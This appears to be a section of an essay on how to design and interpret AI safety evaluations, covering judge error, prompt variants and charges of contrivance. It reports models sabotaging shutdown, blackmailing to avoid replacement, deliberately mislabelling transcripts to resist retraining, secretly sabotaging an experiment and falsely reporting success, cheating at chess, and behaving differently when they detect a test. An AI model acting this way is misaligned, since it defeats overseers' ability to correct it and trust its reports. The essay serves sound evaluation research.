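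### Long scenarios

A run is usually cheap if it consists of a short question and answer. In an agentic scenario, the model works through a task over many steps, using tools and reading files, and at each step it processes everything so far. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 1.3 million tokens in one run. Developers usually charge less for text the model has already processed, but a run can still cost dollars instead of a fraction of a cent. At $3 a run, the 1,000 runs in the first table would cost $3,000.

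The variants are also harder to produce. If a variant moves the scenario from a factory to a hospital, the file names, equipment records and tool outputs all have to change consistently, and a reviewer has to check them. The software around the model can also vary. Messing treats a different system prompt, set of tools or control program as a different prompt variant, because any of them can change the result. A researcher who can build only eight good agentic scenarios in a month won't have 200 variants, even if runs become very cheap.

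### Judge errors over thousands of runs

Extra runs reduce random error, but according to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), neither more responses nor more calls to the same judge will reduce the judge's systematic bias.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the bias arises. Let θ be the true behaviour rate. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it recognises a falsified log, and its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it passes an honest one. The rate that the judge reports is, on average,

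p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose the model falsifies 2% of logs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 runs, the judge will flag about 670 logs, of which 490 are honest. The reported rate will be about 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval will be narrow, about 6.2% to 7.2%, but it won't include the true rate.

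As the behaviour gets rarer, a larger share of a judge's detections are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will produce about as many false detections as true ones.

Comparing conditions removes part of the judge's error. If the judge is equally accurate in both, its false alarms largely cancel, and the measured difference is the true one multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. Here that is 0.85, so a six-point effect appears as 5.1 points. But the inserted sentence may also affect the judge. Suppose the threat of replacement has no effect on the tested model, which falsifies 12% of logs in both conditions, but doubles the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The measured effect will then be 4.4 points, and with enough runs it will be highly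 significant. To prevent this, the researcher can remove the inserted sentence from the text that the judge reads, along with any mention of it in the model's response.

The researcher can also correct the rate by rearranging the formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This requires estimates of q₀ and q₁, which come from transcripts labelled by people. Lee and colleagues give an example with a reported rate of 30%, a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%. In that example, an interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 labelled cases, even with unlimited runs. At $5 a label, those cases would cost $1,000.

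Measuring rare behaviour takes many more labels. In the example with a true rate of 2%, if only 100 honest logs are labelled, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500 honest logs. Lee and colleagues save some labels by first labelling about ten cases of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

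Few alignment studies seem to make this correction, but *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, does so for its free-text tests. It calculates the intervals for its realistic scenarios by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the human-labelled examples, so the intervals include uncertainty about the judge as well as about the tested model.

Using several judges also helps if their mistakes differ. Messing had three language models rate 141 responses to safety prompts under different versions of the rating instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, although it mattered more in combination with particular judges. Using three judges and three sets of instructions cut the standard error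 by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times the original cut it by only another 5%. These figures measure disagreement among judges, so an error that all three make would not show up in them.

### Transcripts nobody reads

At two minutes per log transcript, a person would need 200 hours to read the results of 600 prompts run ten times each. Researchers therefore read a sample or none at all, and can miss problems that a reader would notice at once, such as a model misunderstanding who would see the log or returning no text. *The LALA Benchmark* had such failures and recalculated the affected models' scores using only responses that contained something to assess.

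Reading only the transcripts that the judge flagged exposes false alarms but not misses, which may be the larger problem in long conversations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of AI agents that handle customers' transactions over many turns. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the paper estimates that the true share is between 29% and 56%. In one batch the judge reported no defects, so there were no positive results to scale up and no formula could correct the rate. A near-zero rate from a judge that misses many defects is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe.

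If someone reads a random 60 of 6,000 transcripts and finds nothing wrong, a problem could still affect up to about 5% of them. Dividing the reading among flagged runs, unflagged runs and the variants with the most extreme rates is probably better than reading only at random. Researchers should report how many transcripts of each kind people read, since readers of the paper can't otherwise judge how closely anyone looked at the data.

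### A few prompts in depth, or many in brief

Suppose two researchers each have 1,000 runs. One makes ten controlled changes to each of five base prompts and runs each changed version 20 times. The other runs 200 variants five times each.

The first researcher can get to know the scenarios by removing the manager, making the log private, or replacing the threat to the model with a threat to the pump, and seeing which change stops the falsification. They also have the resources to build realistic agentic scenarios and read a large share of the transcripts. If they only want to show that the model is capable of falsifying a log to avoid replacement, one well-understood scenario can be enough.

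Repeated runs also reveal behaviour that a single response would miss. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each of its data-science prompts about 100 times and finds systematic instability in whether models complete the task, get it right and write code that runs. Haase and colleagues found that average originality settled after relatively few runs, but that rare exceptional responses required at least 50. Grok 4.1 ranked third on average, yet produced 66 of the most original 1% of responses, 5.5 times as many as chance would predict. In a safety study, a model could similarly have an ordinary average but an unusual number of severe failures.

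But five base prompts are weak evidence of how models usually behave, and the second researcher's variants are much better suited to that question. Small prompt sets can make claims about usual behavior look firmer than they are. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt when given the same request again. He then redrew the prompts at random many times and recalculated the ranking. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the redraws, but the top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

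The second researcher can recover some of the advantages of testing individual variants many times by holding back part of the budget. Running 200 variants four times each uses 800 runs and raises the standard error of the average only from 1.41 to 1.54 points. The remaining 200 runs are enough to test the ten most suspicious variants 20 more times each. Reading all 200 new transcripts would take less than seven hours.

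## Which charges of contrivance the method answers

Critics may still call the test contrived even after a researcher has run 200 machine-written variants of the maintenance log prompt. They use that word for at least five different complaints, and a large set of variants addresses some of them much better than others.

| Complaint | What it would mean for the log prompt |
|---|---|
| The author selected the prompt because it worked | Nine other wordings produced few falsified logs, and the author left them out |
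| The wording is ambiguous | The model may have thought its job was to keep faults out of the log |
| The prompt pushes the model towards the behaviour | The manager demands that the model stay in service at all costs, and lying is the only way to do it |
| The situation is unrealistic | No factory would tell a model that an honest entry will lead to its replacement |
| The model can tell that it is a test | The model falsifies the log because the prompt reads like an experiment about rogue AI |

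### The defence and its weak point

Researchers usually give three reasons why their result is not due to cherry-picking. They tested many variants. Nobody picked the variants by hand, because a generator wrote them all and the researchers set the rules for discarding them in advance. The generator's instructions are public, so anyone can produce a fresh set and repeat the test.

This is a good argument about the sentences in the prompt, but the author still chose the recipe (the base prompt, the generator and its instructions) and may have tried several. Suppose the average behaviour rate varies between reasonable recipes with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An author who tries ten recipes and publishes the one with the highest rate will report a figure about six points above the typical recipe's. Using hundreds of variants per recipe won't correct this, because the confidence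 interval only describes the recipe the author kept.

Publishing the recipe for generating prompts helps less than it seems to, because anyone who reruns it will get roughly the published result, even if the author chose the recipe because it gave that result. Writing a new recipe to test the same claim is a better check. Preregistration also helps, as does having a critic write the generator's instructions, since a critic has no reason to favour instructions that produce the behaviour.

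### How far wording can move an answer

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, measured how far choosing among harmless wordings can move a model's answer. One of their prompts is a six-sentence story about a woman on a walk, followed by an unrelated question about whether it is right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater harms. With the original story, Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability. After they replaced each sentence with a carefully chosen paraphrase, it answered "yes" with 99.93% probability.

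To find such prompts, they wrote a longer story of 20 sentences with ten possible wordings for each. They tested 12,000 random combinations on each model and fitted the formula

log-odds of "yes" = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β₂₀(s₂₀),

where β_i(s_i) is the effect of using wording s_i for sentence i. They fitted similar formulas to prompts that varied typing errors, lists of animals or technical metadata. In a typical case, simply adding up the effects explained about three quarters of the variance among prompts that they had not used for fitting. They then combined wordings whose effects pointed the same way, tested the 100 most promising prompts in each direction, and kept the most extreme.

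The log-odds for the two extreme prompts differed, on average, by about ten standard deviations of the random prompts' log-odds. If the two extremes are equally far from the average and the log-odds follow a bell curve, fewer than one random prompt in a million would be as extreme as either. An author is therefore very unlikely to write such a prompt by accident. But an author can produce one by deliberate selection, and a reader who examined every sentence would find nothing suspicious.

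Selecting sentence by sentence is also more powerful than selecting among complete prompts. The best of ten complete prompts is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Suppose an author instead writes two versions of each of 20 sentences and always keeps the one that produces more of the behaviour. If the effects add up and the author measures them accurately, the finished prompt will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, as extreme as the best of 100 complete prompts. A real author would judge from a few runs and make many wrong choices, so the shift would be smaller.

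Newer models that reason before answering are also susceptible. With GPT-5.6-terra, changing only the typing errors in the story raised the probability of "yes" from 31% to 87%, based on 100 new runs of each prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose a model and question for which the answer wasn't already nearly certain, so the result doesn't show that typing errors can turn a firm refusal into agreement. Their main experiments also forced a choice between two short answers, whereas falsifying a log may take several steps, and the model could do something else at any of them.

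The method is a strong answer to this kind of selection because a random set of variants shows what results most wordings produce, so a hand-tuned prompt will stand out. A critic can test for this by having a generator paraphrase the published prompt 100 times. If the original produces falsified logs in 45% of runs and nearly all the paraphrases produce them in 5% to 20%, the critic has good evidence that the published wording was unusual.

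Using many variants doesn't rule out contrivance in the text they all share, such as a single threat inserted into all 100 templates. In preliminary tests, Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the relative effects of their chosen cues could persist when they paraphrased the surrounding prompt.

### Ambiguous instructions

Paraphrasing removes ambiguity caused by one unlucky phrase. It does much less to resolve ambiguity in the situation the prompt describes, as in the dispute over whether models resist being shut down.

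Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage their own shutdown. In its test, a model solves a series of maths problems and is told partway through that requesting the next problem will shut it down. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes that the models were unsure which of two conflicting instructions took priority. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so looking at a file first counted as a failure.

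| Condition | Share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a shutdown and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| The prompt adds that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over other instructions | 100% |
| The prompt also warns that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

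Under the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all their runs, 500 for each model. The models' written reasoning supports the explanation too. Without a warning, 33% of Gemini's failures included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included such reasoning.

Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They say they never claimed the models had a drive to survive, and that the models seem to resist shutdown mainly to finish the task. But they found that giving the shutdown instruction precedence didn't stop the behaviour in every model. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's prompt, which should carry more authority, made resistance more common. Harder maths problems made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the models resisted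 only because easy problems made the test look like a puzzle.

In Google DeepMind's environment, Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance less than Google DeepMind's own prompts did. Both teams had written their clarifications by hand, and Google DeepMind had revised its wording after seeing results. For example, it added a reminder to keep requesting problems because Gemini sometimes stopped without requesting anything. Its prompt was therefore partly selected for removing the behaviour, although the team checked for this by trying the same prompt on the two OpenAI models.

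A large set of variants would help with this part of the dispute. A generator could write 100 versions of the sentence giving shutdown precedence, and both teams could run them all. Palisade's wordings would look unrepresentative if 95 versions produced full compliance, and Google DeepMind's would if only 20 did.

But 100 paraphrases of the original prompt would not have revealed the problem, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the conflict between the task and the shutdown. Reviewers checking that the meaning stays the same would discard a variant that happened to say which instruction took priority. The researcher would find that models resist shutdown under almost any wording, and might wrongly take that as evidence of a drive to survive. Someone has to think of the other interpretation and write a condition that rules it out.

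Even the clarified prompts leave some uncertainty about motives. A model would comply every time if it had no preference about shutdown, or if it had a mild preference that a clear instruction outweighed. Google DeepMind accepts that both sets of results are compatible with such a preference, and argues that this environment is too noisy to measure it. Not every model resisted, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

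Clearer instructions can also change how a model behaves without making it behave as the researcher wanted. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction. The accurate label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls.

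Some of the Claude models' reasoning relied on a loophole, namely that a model that refuses for ethical reasons is complying with its developer's guidelines. When Lynch and colleagues closed the loophole with a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7% of calls. But it now returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, and the researchers found that most of these were deliberate refusals. It still gave the accurate label in only about 18%. An open refusal is much less worrying than a false label, so the ambiguity mattered, but it does not explain why the model avoided the accurate label.

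### Pressure towards the behaviour

The best-known general criticism of such studies is by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

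Enthusiasm for ape language research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing Nim to make the appropriate signs. Running many variants and counting every result would remove the reliance on anecdotes but not the cueing. If every session contains the same cue, running a thousand sessions will only measure the response to that cue more precisely.

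Summerfield and colleagues see similar cues in research on scheming. In some studies, researchers tell a model to pursue its goal at all costs and then offer an unethical way to reach it. Their main example of a contrived scenario is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models with access to a company's emails learned that they were about to be replaced and that an employee was having an affair. Some models used the affair for blackmail. Because the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the models under strong pressure, Summerfield and colleagues argue that we can learn little from the study about how often models would resort to blackmail in "a less contrived scenario".

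Machine-written variants do not answer this criticism if they all keep the pressure. They can make the problem worse, because a generator given the hypothesis may add hints.

Answering the criticism requires a comparison instead, such as the one Summerfield and colleagues suggest about dessert. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as other models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown results may show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. For the log, the researcher could tell the model to record every fault but add that head office prefers short entries. If the model leaves out faults as often to keep the entry short as to avoid replacement, the threat of replacement has no special effect.

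Anthropic researchers have answered the criticism of the blackmail study by describing it as a stress test, a deliberate search for situations in which safety training fails. They say that they were open about its lack of realism, and argue that a model should not blackmail anyone even in a strange situation with few alternatives. This is a fair defence of the study as a search for failures, but it means accepting that the results can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

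A better way to deal with pressure is to test its effect directly, as Lynch and colleagues did in their labelling experiment. They kept the transcripts the same and changed what the prompt said about the consequences of each label.

| Stated consequence | Mythos Preview's wrong labels |
|---|---|
| An accurate label will help train the refusals away | 85.6% |
| A wrong label will help train them away | 16.7% |
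| None | 27.8% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut wrong labels from 74.4% to 3.3%, so the pressure did affect the answers. Because the researchers measured this effect directly, a critic can't dismiss the result by saying the prompt contained pressure.

However, each percentage comes from 90 calls on only 18 transcripts. The published intervals treat each call as a separate observation, so they are probably too narrow for a claim about transcripts in general. The differences for these two models are so large that wider intervals would hardly matter. A more important limit is that the researchers chose transcripts in which a Claude model had refused to cause distress to AI systems or to help with mass surveillance. Claude models might label other kinds of refusal accurately.

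### Unrealistic situations

A generator can move the log scenario from a factory to a hospital or a ferry, but each version will still contain someone who tells the model in writing that it will be replaced if it is honest. Critics who find that coincidence implausible will find it implausible in all 100 versions.

The researcher can estimate how often the model falsifies logs in this kind of situation, but not how often the situation arises. If the model falsifies 18% of logs under the threat, and such a threat accompanies one log in 100,000, the researcher would expect it to cause about two falsified logs per million. Testing more variants will make the 18% more precise, but the frequency of the threat has to be estimated from records of how companies use the model or guessed.

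Variants can provide some evidence about realism if some are more realistic than others. Reviewers could rate every scenario for plausibility before any runs, and the researcher could then compare the behaviour rate in the most and least plausible thirds. If the rate is 25% in the least plausible third and 5% in the most plausible, the average probably overstates the problem. If the two rates are the same, the critic's objection is weaker. But the comparison needs some scenarios that reviewers find believable, and it could mislead if those scenarios also put less pressure on the model.

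Rare situations can still matter, because someone attacking an AI agent could put an improbable story into an email or web page that the agent will read. Attackers may deliberately create a situation that would hardly ever arise by chance, because it works. A test's lack of realism is therefore a weak objection if a developer is using the test to prepare for such attacks, but a much stronger one if a researcher is using it to predict what a model will do in an ordinary office.

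### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently if a prompt looks like a test. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes experiments on this totalling 32,170 runs. One experiment compared six models from four developers on prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had labelled as coming from evaluations or from ordinary deployment. Refusals were 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more common on the evaluation prompts, depending on the model. The difference remained significant in five of the six models after a Holm–Bonferroni correction.

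This is only a correlation. People who write evaluation prompts often ask for harmful things on purpose, so models might refuse these prompts more often even if they couldn't recognise a test. Separating the two explanations would require evaluation and deployment prompts that make the same requests.

Other experiments in the project come closer to this, because they added a sentence to the prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. On prompts relevant to safety, one of Anthropic's Opus models refused less often with the sentence, while a Qwen 3 model refused more often. A researcher therefore can't assume that recognisable tests always make models look safer, or apply one correction to every model.

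None of the sentence's three clauses had a significant effect by itself after correction, but for both of these models the separate effects added up to roughly that of the whole sentence. Small wording effects accumulated similarly in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's experiments. If recognition also depends on many weak cues, deleting the most obvious one from a prompt may do little to prevent it. Adding variants from the same generator may not help either, since they are likely to share stylistic features.

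Researchers often look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, which is worth doing, but *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that such remarks did not reliably indicate changes in refusals. Lynch and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a scenario in which a model works as a research agent and objects to an experiment. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded.

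Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These rates are similar, but 20 runs are far too few to show that recognising a test made no difference. A model may also recognise a test without writing about it.

The test may also have been in a model's training data. The Aithos Foundation gives this explanation for Llama 3's much higher rate on the published insider-trading prompt than on shorter versions. The original publication included a marker string to help developers keep the prompt out of training data, but nobody outside the companies can easily check whether they excluded it.

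The foundation's results for older models fit its explanation less well. Llama 2's rate rose as variants approached the original prompt's length and stayed high for much longer ones, and the original prompt didn't stand out. That looks more like an effect of length or detail than of memory. Claude Haiku 3's rate peaked around the original length and fell on either side, as one might expect if the model had learned something about the original prompt.

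New machine-written variants avoid this problem only if they differ enough from the published prompt. Qwen 3 still made the illegal trade in many runs on slightly shorter variants, so if familiarity with the prompt was the cause, rewording it at about the same length did not remove that familiarity. A generator should write new scenarios that test the same claim, and the researcher should keep some private for later tests.

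### When one prompt is enough

The strongest objection to the method is that it is often unnecessary. If a developer says that its model never falsifies logs, a single falsified log disproves the claim, whether the researcher tried one prompt or 10,000 to get it. On this view, the method matters only for claims about how often a behaviour occurs or what causes it.

The objection is right about much safety research. The researchers who wrote the insider-trading prompt called their result an existence proof and said they did not aim to draw conclusions about likelihood. Stress tests also aim to show that a behavior is possible. A developer that sees one convincing case of blackmail has something to fix, and waiting for 200 variants would only delay the fix.

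But even a claim that something happened once has to describe it accurately. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so readers can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie. The example shows only that a model and a person together deceived a worker, though many readers took it to show more.

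A similar problem arose in a study of models that cheat at chess. According to Summerfield and colleagues, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may just be a bad one, so a single example doesn't show that the model cheated.

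Existence claims can also be too easy to establish. A model ordered to falsify a log will usually do so, and a long enough search may find an innocent-looking prompt that has the same effect. The claim is informative only if it limits the kind of prompt allowed, and readers also need to know how long the search took. Palisade's researchers agree that search length matters, and say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt. If only one scenario in 1,000 produced the behaviour, two random attempts would have a 0.2% chance of finding it. Their early success therefore suggests that the behaviour was not extremely rare among the scenarios they would think of trying, though researchers who choose scenarios that seem promising are not sampling at random.

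Comparisons between models also need more than one example. Of the 11 models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in the scenario about the unwanted experiment, in one of 20 runs. Gemini's secret interference proves that it can sabotage work covertly, but is weaker evidence that Gemini is unusually prone to doing so. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that other models might fail in a version tailored to them. The contrast between Gemini and Opus 4.5 is more convincing because the scenario was refined against both. Opus 4.5 never interfered secretly, though it interfered openly in eight runs.

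The blackmail study is a harder case because people remember it as showing that models will blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The words "to avoid being replaced" make this a claim about cause, although it sounds like an existence claim that a single transcript could establish. One transcript can show that the model blackmailed someone after learning it would be replaced, but not what it would have done without that news, even if its reasoning mentions replacement.

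A critic of the study showed why this matters by rewriting the scenario to make it more plausible. In the new versions, the company was only switching one product from Claude Opus 4 to a rival model, and its employees behaved more professionally. The critic ran three versions ten times each. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of the 30 runs, but in about half it tried to prevent the switch in some way, often describing the switch as a threat to its existence.

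In one version, the critic then removed the system prompt instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten new runs, the model no longer attempted self-preservation. But removing the same instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

The claim that Claude Opus 4 can resort to blackmail without that instruction therefore still stands. The explanation is much less certain. A fall from about half the runs to none is probably not due to chance, but with only ten runs, the true rate without the instruction could still be above 20%. The critic also wrote the versions by hand, so the same doubts about selected wording apply to these tests as to the original study.

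A better study would have a generator write 100 versions of the original scenario, each with two gaps. One gap would contain either the news of the replacement or an irrelevant announcement, and the other either the instruction about goals or an irrelevant instruction. If the news of replacement increased blackmail only when the instruction was present, the instruction would be an essential part of the explanation. If it increased blackmail about equally with and without the instruction, the claim that models blackmail to avoid being replaced would be much stronger. Even a thousand paraphrases of the original scenario could not distinguish these two results if they all kept the instruction.
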